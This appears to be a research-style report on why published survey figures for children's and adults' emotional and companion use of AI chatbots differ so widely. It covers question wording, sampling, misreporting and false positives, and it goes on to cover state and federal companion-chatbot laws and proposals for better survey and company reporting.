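An earlier announcement, Aura's *Kids Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Sex and Romance* (2025), reported that 36% of children's conversations with companion apps, which few children use, were sexual or romantic role-play. Aura also announced that messages to AI companions averaged 163 words. In the later paper, which included companion apps, the average was about 9 words per message, and the highest figure for any app-day was 124. The 163 words may be the average length of a whole conversation.

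When the paper came out, Aura (2026) reported that "the majority of kids (62%)" use AI as a tool. But 62% is the share of app-days, and 83% of children do so.

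## Why the figures differ: wording, sampling and misreporting

The published figures differ in what they count, the period they cover, the denominator they use and the population they describe. The table compares the main ones, including figures from a survey of US high school students that Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee published in *Hand in Hand* (2025) for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit that campaigns for digital rights.

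| Figure | What counts | Period | Share of | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | Any interaction with "AI companions", including ChatGPT used as one | None stated | US teenagers | Probability panel plus volunteers | Robb and Mann |
| Nearly 60% | Any AI use when sad, stressed or lonely | None stated | US middle and high school students | 21 partner schools and districts | The Jed Foundation |
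| 42% | Mental health support, for the student or a friend | Past school year | US high school students | Online, with quotas | Laird and colleagues |
| 33% | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction | Past year | UK adults | Paid volunteers matched to the census | Kirk and colleagues |
| 32% | Discussing feelings or personal problems | Ever | US children aged 9 to 17 | Probability panel | Common Sense Media |
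| 31% | Personal and emotional support, including help with important decisions | None stated | UK adults who use chatbots weekly | Survey of 2,000 adults | *Large Language Models in the UK* |
| 19.2% | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | US people aged 12 to 21 | RAND's own panel | McBain and colleagues |
| 16% | Companionship | Ever | US adults | Probability panel | AP-NORC |
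| 12% | Emotional support or advice | Ever | US teenagers | Probability panel, through parents | McClain and colleagues |
| 12% | Support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness | Nine months | US children who use AI apps | Families with monitoring software | Maheux |
| 10% | Emotional support or advice | None stated | US adults | Probability panel | Pew Research Center |
| 2.9% | Affective conversation | April 2025 | Claude conversations | Random sample of records | Anthropic |
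| 1.9% | Message about relationships or personal reflection | 2024–25 | ChatGPT messages | Random sample of records | OpenAI |

The definition makes the biggest difference. Among the teenagers Robb and Mann surveyed, 72% had used an AI companion and 12% used one for emotional or mental health support, a sixfold gap within a single survey. Anthropic's figure of 2.9% is about four times smaller again. It counts conversations rather than people, but it also covers a different product and age group, so the change of unit can't explain the whole difference.

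### Same people, different questions

Comparisons within one survey are the best available evidence that estimates depend on the question asked, because the same people answered on the same day. In the Jed Foundation's survey of students, the figure is nearly 60% when the question is about bad moods and just over 10% when it is about companionship. In Pew's survey of adults, using chatbots for emotional support is two and a half times as common as using them for companionship.

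In Thorn's 2025 survey of minors, 67% had used a chatbot or companion, 30% had sought help from one after something scary or confusing, and 29% had asked one for guidance on a "sensitive or intimate topic" (Education Week, 2026). That phrase covers questions about puberty as well as heartbreak, which may be why the 29% figure is more than twice Pew's 12% for emotional support.

When different organisations ask US teenagers roughly the same question, they get similar answers: 12% for Pew, 12% for Robb and Mann's item on emotional support, and about 16% for RAND's under-18s. Changing the pollster, the sample and the date by a few months therefore moves the figure by about four percentage points, far less than the sixty points that a change of question can produce among the same teenagers.

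Most of these contrasts compare different behaviours. A student can truthfully say that she uses AI when stressed but doesn't use it for companionship. The contrasts therefore show that definitions matter, but not how much results would differ between two wordings of the *same* question. The Character.AI study comes closer, because both of its survey questions were meant to identify companion users. The forced choice put the share at 11.8%, and the free description put it at 51%.

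### Experiments on wording

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording only by randomly assigning people different versions of a question. Most such experiments are older than chatbots, but several apply directly to surveys of chatbot use.

*Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) found that people report more items when they have to answer yes or no to each one than when they tick all that apply. A tick-list lets people stop once they have found a few answers that fit. Pew asked teenagers to answer yes or no to each purpose, while Robb and Mann let them select from a list. Robb and Mann would probably have found a higher figure with Pew's format, so the matching 12% figures may be partly a coincidence.

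Examples in a question also change the answers. In experiments on diet questions, Tourangeau and colleagues (2014) found that people reported eating more of a type of food when the examples were common foods than when they were rare ones. The examples seem to help people remember as much as they clarify the category. *Large Language Models in the UK* gives "asking for help with important decisions" as an example of personal and emotional support, which would remind many people of a conversation about a mortgage or a new job. Pew gives no examples, so people have to think of their own.

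A list of uses can broaden a category in the same way. Elon University's 27% figure for "significant" emotional or social dealings with AI comes from a survey of 4,268 internet users on YouGov's polling panel. The Imagining the Digital Future Center, which ran the survey with the university's polling unit, identified "AI companion users" in two steps, with the help of a list of uses. The list includes companionship when lonely and romantic chat, but also using AI "to amuse or entertain themselves", which would describe someone who asks ChatGPT for limericks.

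People can infer what is normal from the answer scale. Schwarz's 1999 article describes a German experiment in which people reported how much television they watched each day. Among those given a scale that ran from half an hour to "more than two and a half hours", 16% picked the top answer. Among those whose scale ran from "up to two and a half hours" to more than four and a half, 38% reported watching more than two and a half hours. People who weren't sure seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale described the average viewer and placed themselves near it.

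Scales for chatbot use could have a similar effect. On a scale from "several times a day" to "never", "a few times a month" looks modest, so a teenager who can't remember may choose it. *Large Language Models in the UK* avoids numbers and offers four answers from "Never" to "Very often", but once a week may seem very often for discussing a divorce and hardly ever for looking things up.

There appears to be no published split-ballot experiment on emotional or companion use of chatbots. The nearest is a small one about teachers, which Laird and colleagues mention in a footnote. They asked some special education teachers about using AI for individualised education programs, which are plans for pupils with disabilities, and asked others about both these programs and a second type of plan. The results were similar, so the researchers combined them. But with only 275 of these teachers, or about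 137 in each half, they could easily have missed a difference of less than roughly 12 percentage points.

### "They or a friend of theirs"

In a Center for Democracy & Technology survey of 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, conducted between June and August 2025, 42% said that they *or a friend of theirs* had used AI as a friend or companion in the past school year. The figure was also 42% for mental health support and for escaping from real life, 43% for relationship advice and 19% for a romantic relationship.

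Even the centre's own descriptions differ. The report's captions read "they or a friend of theirs", but the subheading of the centre's press release reads "they or someone they know". The second phrase covers far more people, since a student may know many people who are not friends. Newser's *High-School Kids Are Dating AI Now* omitted the reference to friends or acquaintances and reported that 42% "said they've used AI for companionship".

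Asking students whether they or anyone they know use AI as a companion can make a rare behaviour look common. Suppose 5% of students do so and each student knows the habits of ten others. A student would answer no only if none of the 11 people, including the student, used AI this way. The chance of that is 0.95 to the power of 11, or about 0.57, so about 43% of students would answer yes.

This calculation assumes that every student correctly knows the habits of exactly ten friends, that everyone answers honestly, and that companion users are spread at random among groups of friends. The last assumption is doubtful because friends copy one another. If everyone in a group of friends behaved the same way, and 5% of students used companions, only 5% would answer yes. Users may also have fewer friends than average, which would lower the result, while rumours about who is "dating" a chatbot would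 raise it.

The next table works backwards, keeping the same assumptions but varying the number of friends.

| Friends whose habits each student knows | True share if 42% say yes | True share if 19% say yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% |
| 1 | 24% | 10% |
| 2 | 17% | 7% |
| 5 | 9% | 3% |
| 10 | 5% | 2% |

Other results from the same survey suggest that ten friends is too many. The researchers asked about schoolwork in the same way, and 64% of students said that they or a friend had used AI for tutoring or feedback. Half of the students had used AI for school themselves. If 30% had used it for tutoring, and each student had ten friends whose use was independent, 98% should have said yes. The 64% figure would fit students answering for themselves and about two friends.

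If each student answered for themselves and two friends, the 42% for companionship would correspond to a true share of about 17%. But students presumably know less about their friends' private chats than about their friends' homework. If many answered only for themselves, the true share could be well above 17%. It could be anywhere from about 5% to 42%, so the result is almost useless for estimating how many students have an AI companion.

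Laird and colleagues put more weight on a comparison of students by how many ways they said their school uses AI. On each of the three items that 42% of students overall said yes to, the figure was between 23% and 27% among students who reported few or no school uses, and between 59% and 63% among those who reported many. Newser quotes Laird as saying that students who report more school uses are more likely to report things like "I know someone who considers AI to be a friend".

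AI in the classroom may well lead students to use it in their private lives, but the two would also be linked in the survey if some students say yes to most questions. A student who agrees to every listed school use of AI and every listed kind of conversation would be in the top group on both measures. Students at schools that use a lot of AI may also hear more about what their friends do with it.

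### Who ends up in the sample

Estimates can differ greatly between samples even when the question stays the same. *Use of AI for emotional support* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that 59% of British respondents had used a language model for emotional support, compared with 31.5% of Americans and 20.2% of the French. Translation might explain part of the gap between Britain and France, but not the gap between Britain and the United States. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, reports 4,600 participants, or about 650 per country if the researchers divided them evenly.

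The gap between the British and American figures seems more likely to come from a difference in how the researchers recruited people in each country. British people may confide in AI more than Americans do, but it would be surprising if they were almost twice as likely to. Kirk and colleagues asked a broader question, and their figure for UK adults was only 33%.

Opt-in panels are a particular concern because some volunteers click through surveys for the money. In 2022, Pew Research Center asked people on such a panel whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear-powered submarine. Among those under 30, 12% said yes, although the true share is practically zero.

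False answers distort estimates of rare behaviours more than estimates of common ones, as Robb and Mann's survey of 1,060 teenagers shows. About a third of the teenagers (341) came from an opt-in panel. Overall, 72% of the sample said they had used AI companions. Even if all 341 had claimed this falsely, about 58% of the teenagers from the probability panel would still have reported using them, ignoring the weights. False answers from the opt-in panel therefore can't explain the 72%. But only 8% of the sample, about 85 teenagers, reported romantic or flirtatious interactions. If 12% of the opt-in group had picked that answer carelessly or as a joke, they would make up about half of the 85.

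Some teenagers give joke answers to surveys. In a large US study of adolescent health, pupils filled in a questionnaire at school, and interviewers later visited some of them at home. Fan and colleagues reported in 2006 that about 99% of those who had claimed at school to have an artificial limb did not have one. Claiming to have an AI girlfriend would appeal to the same pupils. Nobody seems to have measured how many teenagers joke in surveys about chatbots.

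A newer problem is that participants may use AI to write their answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked participants at the end of a survey whether a language model had helped them fill it out, and promised that their answer would not affect their pay. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 38.8% said yes. On Prolific, which supplied the participants for the UK survey on emotional purposes and the Character.AI study, nobody said yes. That is reassuring about Prolific, although people can lie about this too.

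AI-written answers could raise or lower estimates of chatbot use, since a model filling in a questionnaire might either deny having an AI friend or invent one. People who use a chatbot to answer surveys are probably heavy chatbot users, so excluding their answers may lower the estimate by removing real users.

### How well people report what they do

People are poor judges of how much they use their devices. A meta-analysis by Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021, *Nature Human Behaviour*) combined 44 studies that compared people's own estimates with device or network logs. The estimates had a correlation of 0.38 with logged use, so they account for only about 14% of its variation. Questionnaires about *problematic* use, such as feeling unable to stop, had a correlation of 0.25 with logged use.

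In 49 comparisons of average use, people's estimates were too high in 23, too low in 23, and within 5% of logged use in only three. A pollster therefore can't correct for misreporting by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Parry and colleagues also cite several studies in which people's accuracy in reporting their media use depended on how much they used media, and one in which it depended on their well-being. If lonely people overestimate how often they talk to a chatbot, a survey could find a link between loneliness and heavy use that would not appear in usage logs.

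However, this evidence is mostly about phones, and about how much people use them rather than what they use them for. Someone who can't tell whether he spent one hour or two on his phone can still remember whether he has ever told ChatGPT about his divorce. The meta-analysis therefore gives good reason to distrust answers such as "several times a week", but less reason to distrust a yes or no.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), tested how accurately people report what they used a chatbot for. Students at Middlebury College studied a topic and wrote an essay, and the researchers gave some of them a ChatGPT account. A language model then classified what the students had typed into ChatGPT. The table compares its results with the students' own reports.

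| Use of ChatGPT | In the students' chats | In their own reports | Unreported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% | 18% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% | 41% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% | 39% |

The last column shows the gap as a share of the figure from the chats. It is about twice as large for drafting and editing as for asking for explanations, although the researchers had explicitly allowed all these uses. The students were describing a single study session, so forgetting can't explain much of the gap. They may have been reluctant to admit that ChatGPT had written part of an essay. But the classifier also counted small requests that a student might not think of as a separate use, which would widen the gap even if everyone answered honestly.

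### How much people hide

A list experiment can measure how many people have done something they might hide, because nobody has to admit to it individually. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran one with 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. One group saw four harmless statements, such as having had a top mark in a subject. Another group saw the same four plus a statement that they had cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT. Students reported only how many statements were true of them, and the average was 1.821 in the first group and 2.058 in the second. Because students were assigned to the groups at random, the difference of 0.237 means that about 23.7% of them had cheated with ChatGPT.

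When the researchers asked the first group directly, only 9.6% admitted cheating. Taken at face value, this means that more than half of those who had cheated hid it.

The method protects privacy but makes estimates much less precise. The margin of error around the 23.7% runs from about 10% to 37%, so underreporting could be anywhere from almost zero to 28 percentage points. For smaller groups, the results can be absurd. The published figures imply that about minus 10% of women in their first two years had cheated. The students also did not hide everything, since 22.5% openly said that they intended to cheat with ChatGPT in future, about the same share as the list experiment found.

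Cheating is also riskier to admit than confiding in a chatbot. These students knew that their university could expel them for it, whereas a teenager who talks to ChatGPT about feeling lonely risks embarrassment or an awkward conversation with a parent. The true figure for emotional support is therefore not necessarily also more than double the reported one. No list experiment on emotional or companion use appears to exist.

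A University of Chicago study used a simpler kind of indirect question, asking 338 undergraduates about other students' use of AI as well as their own. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI, while 90% believed that the average student did. The researchers suspect that students under-report their own use out of shame. The study's paper, *Underreporting of AI use*, notes that surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points.

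This gap is weaker evidence that students hide their AI use than it appears. If 60% of students use AI, the average student uses it, and all 338 respondents could truthfully have said so. The answers about frequency are stronger evidence. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, co-author Alex Imas says that students most often reported using AI zero or one day a week themselves, but typically estimated four to five days for other students. Even so, students may be overestimating their peers' use because they keep seeing ChatGPT open on other people's laptops. The Hechinger Report points out that students also overestimate how much their classmates drink.

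Privacy also can't prevent underreporting if people don't recognise the behaviour. A spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 US universities used an indirect method and still found that only about 9% of students who used AI had cheated with it, fewer than earlier reports had suggested. Igor Chirikov, who led the survey, told Maya Kapoor of UC Berkeley that the figure was conservative, because students first had to realise that what they had done was not allowed. Similarly, people won't report using a chatbot for emotional support if they think of it as looking for information, even if they are promised anonymity.

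Some respondents probably still hide their emotional use of chatbots. Americans more often say chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026).

### Why rare behaviours look more common than they are

Some people also say yes when the true answer is no, and these false positives distort estimates most when the behavior is rare. Suppose 1% of people have a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and 2% of everyone else says yes by mistake, through carelessness or as a joke. Out of 1,000 people, 10 would say yes truthfully and about 20 would say yes falsely. The survey would show about 3%, three times the true share, and two-thirds of those who said yes wouldn't have such a relationship.

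Realistically, about 2% of people who don't use chatbots weekly might say that they do. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) screened 3,270 people in Britain and found 1,166 who said they used chatbots at least weekly. Of the 1,043 who completed the main survey, 43 then said they did not use chatbots. If the same share of all 1,166 had wrongly reported weekly use, they would make up about 2% of the people screened who don't use chatbots weekly. Some of the 43 may instead have answered the main survey wrongly. Another 102 people failed an attention check.

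Some people also contradict themselves about emotional use. In September 2025, the pollster Verasight surveyed 353 people who said they had used AI for mental health or emotional support. When asked whom they would talk to if they could no longer use a chatbot, 8% replied that they didn't use one for mental health. Some of them may have stopped, or may have wanted emotional support without thinking of it as mental health. Others probably should not have been among the 353.

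Scaling a survey result up to a whole country turns a small error rate into a large number of people. PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* converts RAND's first result, 13.1%, into 5.4 million young people. If 2% of non-users had said yes by mistake and every user had answered correctly, roughly 700,000 of those 5.4 million would be non-users.

### Which way each question is likely to err

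Surveys can exaggerate some kinds of chatbot use and miss others, so the view that they exaggerate and the view that stigma hides use can both be right. For a yes-or-no question, the balance depends on three things: how common the behaviour is, what share of the people who do it say no, and what share of the others say yes. The survey overestimates when the true share is below

*false yes rate ÷ (false yes rate + false no rate)*

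If 2% of non-users wrongly say yes and 30% of users hide their use, the two errors cancel out when the true rate of use is 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or about 6%. Below that rate the survey overstates use, and above it the survey understates use. The break-even rate falls to about 4% if half of users hide their use and rises to about 17% if only a tenth do. Nobody has measured these error rates for emotional use, but the calculation shows why the same survey can overstate romantic use, which is rarer, and understate emotional support.

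Pew's estimates of 12% for teenagers and 10% for adults are more likely to be too low than too high, because they are probably above the turning point unless very few people hide their use. Pew gave no examples to help people remember their use, and the teenagers could answer only with a parent's permission. People who don't think of their conversations as "emotional support" would also be missing from these figures.

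Figures for romantic relationships, daily emotional use and named companion apps are more likely to be too high, at least in surveys with opt-in samples or teenagers who might be joking. Character.ai use fits this pattern. In Pew's survey, 9% of teenagers said they used it, but the share was under 4% in Aura's phone records. Some of that gap comes from use that the records missed. Figures for romantic use could still be too low, despite the false positives, if stigma leads nearly everyone who has an AI partner to deny it.

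Broad questions can mislead even when people answer honestly. Robb and Mann's 72% is too high as a measure of companion use, and the Jed Foundation's 60% is too high as a measure of emotional support, because both include people who were doing something else. Students who hide their use lower the estimates, but a very large share would have to do so to offset such broad definitions. Just over 10% of the Jed Foundation's students said they talked to AI for companionship. If the true share were 60%, more than four in five of the students who did this must have denied it, in the same questionnaire in which most students admitted using AI when they were sad, stressed or lonely.

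## Measurements that would serve safety policy

Campaigners and lawmakers have used survey figures on AI companions to argue for new laws, and the meaning of the figures has often changed in the process. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee by Common Sense Media's director of AI programmes, gives the 72% figure under a heading about "the scale of the crisis". It defines AI companions as companion apps, plus chatbots like ChatGPT "when they are used for mental health support or emotional support". The teenagers surveyed had read a wider definition that included chatting about anything on their mind, and only 12% of them reported using AI companions for emotional or mental health support.

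Six weeks later, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), Hawley says that more than 70% of "American children" are "now using" these products. Chris Murphy, a cosponsor, says that nearly 70% of teenagers are turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". Neither senator names a source, but it is probably Common Sense Media's survey, which covered only ages 13 to 17 and counted anyone who had ever used a companion. Murphy's claim is the furthest from the data, since 9% of those teenagers used a companion as a friend, and some of them presumably had human friends too.

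The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of SB 1119 for legislators, reports that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily. These figures come from a report that was already 17 months old. The analysis also explains that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, but does not specify whether the "half" includes teenagers who use only those.

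The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an earlier analysis of the same bill, quotes a magazine article's claim that sexual role-play is the second most popular use of AI. That claim is based on a million ChatGPT logs, but in OpenAI's own sample, games and role-play of every kind made up 0.4% of messages. The two sets of logs must differ greatly in their users or in how they were classified.

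The Assembly analysis also includes a much more useful estimate, based on OpenAI's data, that about 560,000 ChatGPT users may show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The estimate may be rough, but it specifies a number of people, a product and a period.

### Legal definitions and survey definitions

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple smart speakers.

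This definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on what its maker intended or how a particular person uses it. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. SB 1119, which became law in September 2026, keeps the same definition. Its short name, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT.

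Other states' laws cover different sets of chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that most of the 12 laws cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain relationships, but five, including Colorado's, cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". In October, New York added another law, which covers generative AI systems that provide "ongoing, adaptive responses" and exempts narrow business uses, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

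The GUARD Act's definition has changed during its passage. The original text, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship or therapy. Hawley's substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), is based on how a chatbot behaves. It covers chatbots that simulate a relationship or emotional interaction and either suggest affection for the user, take part in conversations with "emotional disclosures from the user", or present themselves as lasting characters.

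The digital rights group EFF calls the new definition narrower but "unclear at the margins". If one teenager tells ChatGPT about the death of someone close, ChatGPT might count as an AI companion only for that teenager, for all users or for none.

The next table applies two survey definitions and one legal definition to invented users. The entries are interpretations, and a court or a survey respondent might read the definitions differently.

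| User | Protected by Adam's Law? | In Common Sense Media's 72%? | In Pew's 12%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl of 15 who uses ChatGPT only for chemistry homework | Probably | No, if she read the definition carefully | No |
| A boy of 14 who tried Character.AI once, as a joke | Yes, while he used it | Yes | No |
| A student of 17 who tells her college's own study chatbot that she is lonely | No, because the law exempts colleges | Yes | Yes |
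| A boy of 13 who role-plays with a video game character that can discuss only the game | No | Possibly | No |

Adam's Law protects teenagers who use ChatGPT only for homework, although a careful survey of companion use would exclude them. This is sensible for a safety law because a safeguard that began when a teenager first confided in the chatbot could come too late. According to Torney's testimony, Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and only gradually turned to it for emotional support. The law's reach should therefore be measured by the share of teenagers who use any capable chatbot, for which Pew's 64% is a better guide than any figure for companion use.

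These definitions also affect which companies have to report anything. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products.

Federal law is still unsettled. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April 2026 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The House passed its own package of child safety bills in June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Law360 expects that package to clash with four proposals from a Senate committee, some of which deal with chatbots (*Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

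### What companies will have to report

From July 1, 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to a crisis service and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. Under the law, the report "shall include only" this information, so it won't contain the number of users, their ages or the time they spend using the chatbots.

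A count of referrals is hard to interpret by itself. Ten thousand referrals could go to 10,000 people once each or to 500 people 20 times each. The number could double because more users are in crisis, because the chatbot has gained users or because its maker has improved detection. OpenAI has voluntarily estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is more informative than anything this law will require. An earlier draft would have helped a little, because it required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

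Adam's Law, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), adds risk assessments and independent audits but little public data. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. Companies don't need to complete a first audit until 2029, and companies with revenue under $500 million, probably including many makers of companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

The July 2026 version of the bill contained several provisions that are not in the final law. Companies would have had to base their risk assessments partly on data from actual use and compare risks across age groups. Qualified researchers would have had access to anonymised, aggregated audit data, and the attorney general would have published a report every year.

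The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could gather similar information for the whole country. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to describe how they measure, test and monitor harm from their chatbots, especially to children. They had 45 days to answer, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The FTC's announced topics include how companies make money from engagement, but not how many children use each chatbot or for how long. The orders also left out Anthropic and the makers of Replika and PolyBuzz.

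### Exposure, intensity, vulnerability and harm

Policymakers need to know how many children are exposed to a risk, how heavily they use the product, how many of them are vulnerable and how many come to harm, and each of these requires a different kind of measurement.

| Question | Suitable measurement | Closest figure so far |
|---|---|---|
| How many are exposed? | Share of all children who used a chatbot in the past year, from a probability sample | 64% of US teenagers use chatbots (Pew) |
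| How heavily do they use it? | Days and minutes per user, from devices or company records | Median of 11 seconds a day among children using AI apps (Aura's records) |
| How many users are vulnerable? | Distress and use, measured in the same people | 57.7% of emotional users had serious emotional problems (Ontario schools) |
| How many are harmed? | Changes over time, compared with similar people who use chatbots less | No reliable estimate |

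An "ever used" figure measures only exposure, so the 72% would stay the same if every occasional user of AI companions became a daily user.

An "ever used" figure would also be slow to show that a law was working. Character.AI, for example, announced a ban on users under 18 in October 2025. Even if the ban had worked perfectly, someone who used the app at 13 would still report having used it in a survey at 17. The share of teenagers who had "ever used" it would not fall to zero until about 2030, when the youngest former users turn 18.

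Records of time spent are the best guide to rules about heavy use. Unless a parent changes the settings, Adam's Law will limit a child to two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots. In Aura's phone records, children who used AI apps spent an average of 2.37 minutes a day on them. Even if all the others had spent no time on the apps, at most 2% of these children could have averaged two hours a day. More children would reach the limit on some days, and Aura's software did not record reading time or browser use. Still, the limit would probably affect few children directly, which the 72% figure does not show.

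To find out how many vulnerable people use chatbots, researchers should measure distress among all respondents, including those who report only practical use. A boy having suicidal thoughts who uses ChatGPT only for homework could still bring them up in his next message. Researchers would miss him if they asked about mental health only among people who report emotional use.

Harm is the hardest to count. Robb and Mann found that about one in three companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, but that could mean anything from a clumsy joke to sexual advances. The Jed Foundation found that students who used AI for companionship or emotional support were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviours, but that history may have begun before they used a chatbot. Court cases and complaints can show that a chatbot contributed to a particular death,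 but they can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

### From percentages to numbers of teenagers

PsyPost converted RAND's 13.1% into 5.4 million people, which implies about 41 million Americans aged 12 to 21, or 4.1 million for each year of age. About 21 million of them would be aged 13 to 17. The table converts three percentages into numbers of teenagers and shows the range in which 95% of survey results would fall by chance if each survey questioned 1,000 teenagers chosen completely at random.

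| True share | Number of teenagers | Range of survey results | Range as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 15 million | 69% to 75% | 14.5 to 15.7 million |
| 12% | 2.5 million | 10% to 14% | 2.1 to 2.9 million |
| 1% | 210,000 | 0.4% to 1.6% | 80,000 to 340,000 |

The formula for the margin of error is

*1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

where *p* is the true share and *n* is the number of people. With *p* at 0.01 and *n* at 1,000, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points. That sounds precise, but it is more than half of the 1% itself, so one survey could find four times as many users as another without any real difference.

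Weighting makes real surveys less precise than simple random samples of the same size. Robb and Mann's margin of error of 4.2 points implies roughly twice the variance. At that variance, a true rate of 1% could appear as anything from about 0.1% to 1.9%. False positives could raise the estimate further.

Trends in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5%, which would mean another 105,000 teenagers, researchers would need about 7,700 teenagers in each survey, before allowing for weighting. OpenAI flagged 0.15% of weekly users for attachment. At that rate, about one in five surveys of 1,000 users would include no such person, and only company records are large enough to measure behaviour this rare.

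The population behind a percentage matters just as much when converting it into a number of people. Hawley's "American children", taken literally, means everyone under 18, about 74 million people. Seventy per cent of them would be 52 million, more than three times the 15 million teenagers that Common Sense Media's survey implies.

### Shared questions and routine wording tests

Researchers could remove much of the confusion by including a few identical questions in every survey. Robb and Mann have already recommended finding out which products respondents have in mind. A fuller set would cover product, purpose, relationship and frequency, for example:

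| Subject | Possible wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Which of these have you typed or talked to in the past seven days? | A list with ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI, Character.AI and others, plus "none" |
| Purpose | In the past seven days, did you use any of them to talk about how you felt, or about a problem with a friend, relative or partner? | Yes or no, with separate items for schoolwork, fun and having someone to talk to |
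| Relationship | Do you think of any chatbot or character as a friend? As a partner? | Yes or no to each |
| Frequency | On how many of the past seven days did you talk to one about how you felt? | 0 to 7 |

Anyone could apply their own definition to these answers. A legislator could count everyone who used a product the law covers, and a psychologist could count those who had talked about their feelings on four or more days. Each survey should also ask about the past year, because a question about one week misses most people who confide in a chatbot only once.

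Asking people on how many days they used a chatbot would avoid vague words about frequency. Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry* reports that roughly a third of teenagers in the United States and Brazil "frequently" used chatbots to role-play, express feelings or socialise, but teenagers may interpret that word differently. The figure also combines role-play for fun with expressing feelings. Separate yes-or-no questions would distinguish the two.

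No wording will be perfect, so pollsters should routinely give different versions to random halves of their sample. The most useful test would repeat Common Sense Media's 2025 question but show the sentence about ChatGPT and Claude to only half of the teenagers. If 72% of those who saw the sentence and 30% of those who didn't said they used companions, the sentence would account for about 42 of the 72 points. With 750 teenagers in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points, or six to seven after weighting.

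Testing two versions of a question, each on half of the sample, would cost almost nothing, because the pollster pays for the same 1,500 interviews either way. The estimate from each version would be less precise, because fewer people answer it. Pollsters could limit the loss of precision by testing one question at a time and leaving the rest unchanged.

Survey researchers should also publish the full questionnaire, including definitions, screening questions and the group each percentage is based on. This would have given Surgo Health's 12% one clear meaning. Companies should publish their classifier instructions, as Anthropic has done for its study of affective conversations. Without them, readers can't check a figure like Aura's "42% of the time".

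### Company reports by user and age

Company reports would be more useful if they gave the share of users as well as the share of messages, because the first can't be calculated from the second. A monthly report could give, for each age group, the number of users, the share who sought emotional support at least once, and the time spent by the median user and by the top tenth. It could give the same figures for companionship and romantic role-play.

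Age groups should soon be easier to report. Companies that choose to determine users' ages under Adam's Law will often receive a signal from the phone or app store that places each user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Companies that let children use their chatbots will also have to track how long children use them to enforce the daily limit. Most of the data for a proper report will therefore exist by the middle of 2027.

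The figures would still depend on each company's classifier. One remedy would be to require every company to run its classifier on the same few thousand invented conversations, labelled by independent experts. If OpenAI's classifier found 90% of the emotional conversations and Google's found 60%, readers would know not to compare their results directly. Using invented conversations would also avoid exposing private chats. But they are usually tidier than real ones, so people would still need to check real conversations, with users' consent.

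Governments are already moving towards standards for measuring suicidal thoughts. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods", and Tobey and colleagues found the same phrase in Hawaii's law. Extending that requirement to emotional dependence would be a modest step, although researchers agree less about how to measure dependence.

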